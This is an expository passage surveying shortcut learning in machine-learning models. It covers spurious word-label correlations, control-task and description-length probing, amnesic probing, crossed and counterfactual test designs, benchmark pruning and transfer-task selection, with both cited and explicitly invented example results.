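Just Train Twice upweights the training examples that a first model gets wrong. When the cue was capitals, Llama made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples, so the method had few examples to upweight. The entanglement penalty doesn't depend on errors, but its probes need examples labelled for the shortcut, so someone has to know about the shortcut first.

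Singh's explanation for the speaker prefix result is that there was almost no entanglement to remove. After ordinary training, entanglement was below 0.01 for both models, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals. The models encoded the prefix clearly, but in a direction separate from sentiment.

The study's plots make this explanation less convincing. In the deep layers, they show entanglement of roughly 0.1 for the speaker prefix, about the same as for word overlap, where the penalty did help. The prefix may also have done less damage for a simpler reason. A clean sentence has no prefix to mislead the model, but it always has some capitalisation. Ordinary sentences are mostly lowercase, so a model that relied only on capitals would label nearly all of them positive and be right about half the time, which fits Llama's 49.0%.

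The results need replication for other reasons too. All four gains from the penalty are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Llama's clean accuracy after ordinary training with capitals is 49.0% in one experiment and 69.6% in the other, perhaps because the second used more training examples. The main results come from a single random seed, and the plots for three other seeds are labeled "illustrative". The fall in clean accuracy is more credible than the gains from the penalty because it appears in both models and fits the other evidence in this report.

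### Do stronger models rely less on cues?

RoBERTa-large did much better than the smaller BERT-base on HANS pairs with no entailment, but its pretraining also used more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's modest advantage over older models on HANS may have come from its pretraining. Pretraining may help because a model that has already learned grammar can use it instead of counting shared words.

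Stronger models are also better at finding cues. In Niven and Kao's test, BERT's best run scored 71% when given only the assumptions, while a simple model that averages word vectors reached 61%. BERT relied less on the single word "not" than the simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when other cues were more useful. Testing a benchmark with a weak baseline may therefore miss cues that a stronger model can exploit.

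These results concern models trained on data containing the cue. A large language model that answers a benchmark without such training has less opportunity to learn the habits of the benchmark's writers, unless its pretraining data included the benchmark or similar questions. None of the tested models wrote out its reasoning before answering. Writing it out might help a model combine several pieces of evidence, or it might merely justify an answer based on a cue.

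### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Most researchers would call the link between "cat" and contradiction an artefact. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) go further and argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows it can also occur in "not amazing" or in sarcasm. A test of understanding should therefore be balanced so that no single word correlates with the label.

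They also show why collecting more data doesn't remove such correlations. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the person building the dataset rejects a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain it. The share of the remaining "amazing" examples that are positive is

*p = 1 / (2 − r)*

If *r* is 0.1, this share is 52.6%, regardless of the dataset's size. A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs *n* times, the usual test statistic is *z = 2√n(p − 0.5)*. With a strict threshold of 5, a word that occurs 100 times must have a share of at least 75% to count as biased, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%.

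Gardner and colleagues used a similar test for three labels and found that even common words in SNLI, such as "for" and "to", were biased toward the neutral label. They tested whether a model had learned these weak correlations by giving it single-word inputs. The probability it gave to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly biased toward that label than for weakly biased words. People never write single-word inputs like these, so the result may exaggerate the effect in ordinary sentences.

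*Informativeness and Invariance* disputes the definition for treating risky correlations like any others. The words "pizza" and "amazing" might both correlate with positive reviews, but for very different reasons, and the correlation with "pizza" is the risky one. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

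The paper also shows that unbiased writing produces correlations. Suppose reviewers use negation 10% of the time, as in "isn't disappointing", whether their opinion is positive or negative. If both opinions are equally common, a favourable adjective such as "delicious" indicates a positive review 90% of the time. The adjectives and the negations would be uninformative on their own only if reviewers used negation in exactly half of their sentences, a condition that almost no natural collection of text would meet.

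Joshi and colleagues object that the definition does not distinguish irrelevant words from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should give the same answer if the name changes. But if the premise is that a sum grows over time, the hypothesis that it "will not grow" is a contradiction only because of "not", so a model has to use that word along with the rest of the sentence.

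They define two probabilities to separate these cases:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the word.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, while "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's representation significantly lowered the model's performance. A remedy that works for backgrounds in bird photographs can therefore fail on language, where the suspect feature is often part of the meaning.

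Gardner and colleagues partly anticipate these objections. They accept that a system for sorting reviews should use the word "amazing", and apply their rule only to tests of whether a machine understands how words combine. Balancing individual words is a reasonable aim for such tests, because it stops a model from scoring well by adding up each word's separate associations. But it does not guarantee a good test, as the paired code words show, and it gives no reason to stop a model from using the word "not".

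## Tests that separate feature quality from shortcuts

A balanced test can catch a model that relies on a suspected cue, but it doesn't answer other questions about the model's features. Researchers have developed separate tests for whether a representation encodes a feature, whether the model uses that feature, whether the feature still works when a correlation no longer holds, and whether it is useful in other settings.

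### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn a task that the encoder knows nothing about. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the same kind of probe a meaningless task. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using 45 tags. They built the *control task* as follows:

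1. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs.
3. Train a probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

Suppose the control task randomly assigns the tag "adverb" to "cow" and "preposition" to "walk". In the real task, "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "cows walk", but in the control task it is a preposition in both. Nothing in a language model's training teaches these pairings, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

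| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes than the linear probe's.

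Comparisons between layers are harder to interpret. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4, entirely because its accuracy on the random tags fell by six points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may do well partly because words are easy to identify from that layer. This casts doubt on the first layer's small lead in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the second layer encodes parts of speech better, because an encoder could raise a probe's selectivity just by discarding information that identifies words.

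*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language, since the best model for it only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another comparison in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word already contains everything needed to look up its tag.

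Researchers can also design a control for one particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful cue. All 50 probes on the paper's main layers beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their scores were higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

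The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but this inference is unreliable if the probe's own data contain a shortcut. In the earlier experiment with digits and textures, probes learned to read the texture, and a control with random labels would not have revealed this. Avoiding the problem requires training and test data for the probe in which the feature and the suspected cue are unrelated.

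### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations.

If the sender and receiver have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives a probability of *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

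The *online code* includes this cost indirectly. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both people then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

*L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)*

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *t₁* is the number of labels in the first block, and *pᵢ* is the probability that a probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one.

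Suppose each of 1,000 photographs is labeled "cow" or "horse". The table compares two invented encoders. Its probabilities are the ones the probe gives to each photograph's correct label.

| Photographs | Encoder D | Encoder E |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, no probe | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 400 | Probability 0.90, 61 bits | Probability 0.60, 295 bits |
| Last 500 | Probability 0.95, 37 bits | Probability 0.95, 37 bits |
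| Total | 198 bits | 432 bits |

By the end the two probes are equally good, but the probe on D needed far fewer examples to get there.

The *variational code* counts the cost of the probe's weights directly:

*L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]*

Here *α* is a distribution over the weights that the two people agree on in advance, and *β* is the distribution after training. *KL(β‖α)* is the number of bits needed to get from *α* to *β*, and the second part is the average number of bits needed to send the labels when the weights *θ* come from *β*. A rule that works with a few imprecise weights therefore takes few bits to send.

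Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with real and random tags. In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. At this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

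Description length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a related experiment, a probe for parts of speech scored 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on the same layer with random weights. The code length was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 kilobits for the random one.

Description length measures something close to availability, because a feature that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. If cows stand on grass in the probe's data, an encoder that represents only the ground will give a short code for "cow". Like selectivity, description length needs data that separate the feature from the cue.

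### Removing a feature

A model may encode a feature that it never uses. Elazar and colleagues test for use by removing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does appreciably better than always choosing the most common label.
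4. Pass the altered representations to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

Removing a direction *u* of length 1 means replacing the representation *h* with *h − (h·u)u*. If *h* is (2, 1) and *u* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h·u* is 2 and the new representation is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with *u* is zero, so it has no component along *u*.

They applied this removal to the last layer of BERT, which had predicted about 94% of words correctly when the words were visible in the input. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

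| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted, random removal | Words predicted, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Removing information about part of speech did much more damage than removing information at random, which is good evidence that BERT's final step uses it. When the words to be predicted were hidden from BERT, removing this information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, the removal made BERT predict "rotate" instead of "and".

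Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Showing that a model encodes a property therefore does not show that the model uses it. Probe accuracy also did not correlate with importance across the six properties they tested, though six are too few to show much about a correlation.

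The conclusion that grammatical relations matter is less secure, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation destroyed it almost as thoroughly as removing the relations did.

### Why removal can damage other features

Removing one direction weakens any feature whose direction overlaps with it. For example, if the vector for a cow's shape has length 1 and its cosine with the grass direction is 0.6, removing the grass direction shortens the shape vector to 0.8.

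A classifier trained to detect grass will use anything in the data that correlates with grass, including horns if most of the cows stand on it. Training it on photographs where grass is equally common with and without cows reduces its reliance on horns, but the directions that represent grass and horns may still overlap.

To check whether removing a property had also removed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of that property as an extra input and retrained the last step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Full recovery is weaker evidence that only the intended property was removed, because the model may use the supplied label to make up for other losses.

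The opposite error is also possible. If removing a feature does not change the model's behaviour, the model may still be using that feature in another form. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may rebuild the feature from what remains. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower.

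### Crossed designs

A *crossed design* pairs every class with every value of the suspected cue, such as cows and horses on both grass and sand. Unlike a single shifted test, it can distinguish a shortcut from a difficult background. The table gives invented accuracies for two networks trained mostly on cows on grass and horses on sand.

| Photographs | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 98% | 98% |
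| Horse on sand | 97% | 72% |
| Cow on sand | 40% | 70% |
| Horse on grass | 45% | 97% |

Both networks do badly with cows on sand. P does well when the animal and ground match its training and badly when they don't, a difference of 55 points on average. For Q, that difference is only 1.5 points, but Q has trouble with sand whichever animal stands on it. A test of only cows on sand would therefore have made the two networks look more alike than they are.

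The same idea can guide the design of training data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on tasks such as judging a mathematical solution, with an opinion about the solution included in the text. In one setting, the opinion was "incorrect" for 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones. The reference models trained on data where each opinion was equally common for right and wrong solutions. Varying the percentage in steps shows how strong a correlation must be before a model starts to depend on it.

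Researchers can often vary how strongly a shortcut predicts the label by selecting examples, without altering any. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* selected chest X-rays so that patients with and without a condition differed in age by about a decade in one training set and had similar ages in another. This avoids unrealistic synthetic images, but it requires enough real patients in every combination of age and disease.

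### Counterfactual pairs

Crossing compares groups of examples, which may differ in other ways. A *counterfactual pair* contains two versions of one example that differ in a single property. The network's answer should stay the same if only the ground changes, but it should change if a horse replaces the cow. Researchers need both tests because a network that answers "cow" to everything would pass the first.

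*Bad Genius* (2026) tests whether systems that search a collection of documents for evidence rely on shortcuts. In its benchmark, documents that contain the evidence tend to have surface features such as shorter filenames or earlier search ranks. A program can reassign these features without changing the question, the answer or the underlying records. If performance then falls, the system must have depended on these features.

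The benchmark's designers also checked it with placebo changes. These help because editing an image can itself disturb a model. For example, pasting a cow onto sand may leave a visible edge around the animal. Pasting it onto a different patch of grass leaves the same kind of edge without changing the cue, so any extra loss on sand is more likely to come from the change of ground.

### Pruning exploitable questions

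Another way to get a cleaner test is to find the questions that a shortcut can answer and delete them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, do this for questions about images and videos. They extend the partial-input baseline by training it on the benchmark itself:

1. Divide the test questions into five groups. Train a model on the text of four groups, including the answers but no images, and test it on the fifth. Repeat until every question has a score.
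2. Remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
3. Retrain and rescore the rest, because removing questions can create new patterns.
4. Stop after a set number of removals, or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

They first measured how much Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, could learn in this way. Its score on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the answers to the counting questions were "2". Training did not help on MMMU, which tests specialised knowledge. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably because it already knew the answers.

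The researchers then pruned 54% of VSI-Bench and tested a video model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. They compared its scores with and without the video.

| Method of pruning | Difference made by the video |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 points |
| Random removal | 12.2 to 12.4 points |
| Algorithm, applied within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 points |
| Filters written by hand | 16.7 points |

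The choice of questions therefore mattered, but the algorithm did worse than people who had studied the benchmark. A version that removed 19.5% of the questions without separating them by type barely differed from random removal.

Even after the benchmark was pruned by hand, the fine-tuned model scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7. Pruning also changed what the benchmark measured, because it removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which prunes tests of truthfulness, lists alternatives that need not shrink a benchmark so much, such as reweighting or rewriting its questions.

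The method assumes that the model searching for shortcuts is at least as good at finding them as the models that will later be tested, so Brown and colleagues describe its score as a lower bound on what a stronger model could exploit. A text-only model also can't find a shortcut in the picture, such as the ground under a cow. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) instead build a test of visual perception that they call "shortcut-free". That description is hard to justify for any test, since a search that finds no shortcuts may have missed some.

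### Choosing transfer tasks

An encoder can pass all these tests for one feature and still be of little use for another task. A transfer test is most informative when it shares as little as possible with training. For example, an encoder trained to recognise farm animals in web photographs with randomly distorted colours could be tested on a task that depends on colour, using images from another source.

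| What the tasks might share | Weak test of transfer | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | New photographs from the same websites | Photographs from a drone |
| Labels | Cow or horse on another continent | Whether a cow is lying down |
| Invariances | Any task in which colour is irrelevant | The colour of a cow's coat |

A dataset from another organisation need not be independent. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut can work in data from both inside and outside the original source, so an external test may miss it. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that a shortcut in a pretrained medical encoder can spread to many later tasks, so several transfer tasks can share the same weakness. For example, good scores on five diseases are less reassuring if all the X-rays came from one hospital whose scanners differ between wards.

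If possible, the new dataset should also have a crossed test set, in case the new readout picks up a shortcut of its own.

Averages can hide a serious loss. The table gives invented accuracies for an old encoder and its replacement.

| Task | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep or goat | 84% | 91% |
| Breed of cattle | 72% | 77% |
| Number of cattle, from a drone | 65% | 68% |
| Colour of coat | 90% | 78% |
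| Average | 77.8% | 78.5% |

The average improves even though the new encoder is 12 points worse at recognising coat colour. Adding two more tasks about species would make the average look even better without improving the encoder. Researchers should therefore report each task separately, along with the largest loss. In a real case, Minderer and colleagues' lens raised the average over 19 tasks but slightly lowered the score on natural photographs.

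### Four tests of one encoder

We can use the same new encoder to illustrate how the tests work together. Suppose its designers used it to tell cows from horses, and the type of ground matched the animal in 95% of the training photographs. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Verdict if testing stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution accuracy | 95% | The network is ready to use |
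| Is shape encoded? Probe on crossed photographs | 90%, against 60% for an untrained encoder and 58% for random labels given to each farm | The encoder has learned shape |
| Is shape used? Accuracy on mismatched photographs after removing it | Falls from 40% to 6%, against 39% after random removal | The network uses shape to some extent |
| Does it hold? Crossed photographs, original readout | 98% when ground and animal match, 40% when they don't | The network will fail in unfamiliar settings |
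| Crossed photographs, new readout | 88% overall | The encoder is worth keeping |
| Does it help elsewhere? Transfer tasks | Better on three, 12 points worse on coat colour | Use it for counting cattle but not for sorting them by colour |

The designers could fit the new readout with deep feature reweighting. If the shape probe had instead scored 60%, the same as on the untrained encoder, they would probably have needed a new encoder, unless whitening the representation raised the probe's score.

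The removal experiment also depends on the choice of test photographs. A network that relied on the ground alone would still score 95% on the same-distribution test, so removing shape would hardly change the score there, and the designers would wrongly conclude that the network made no use of shape. On mismatched photographs, ground and shape indicate different answers, so the drop in accuracy from removing shape becomes visible.

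### Unsuspected cues and tuned tests

Testing animals against different backgrounds requires someone to suspect beforehand that the model may rely on the background. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, observes that modifying datasets to test for shortcuts also requires knowing about the shortcut beforehand. Brown and colleagues' method requires the designer to know only that the image should matter, and BiLRP doesn't require a suspected cue at all.

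Testing every combination of cues is impractical. Two kinds of animal and ten cues with two values each give 2,048 combinations. Testing cues one at a time requires fewer combinations but can mislead, because *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Its UrbanCars dataset therefore controls several cues together.

Tests also lose value when developers tune models on them. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated from VSI-Bench's own templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Anyone who saw only the first figure might have thought the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

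The other measures in this section have similar weaknesses. Discarding word identity can raise selectivity, and making a feature larger in the representation can shorten its code. An encoder that ignores the ground may do well on the crossed test, then fail when a farmer wants to know which fields are flooded. Developers can use these tests to improve an encoder, but they then need a different test, with different data and cues, to check whether the features improved or only the scores did.
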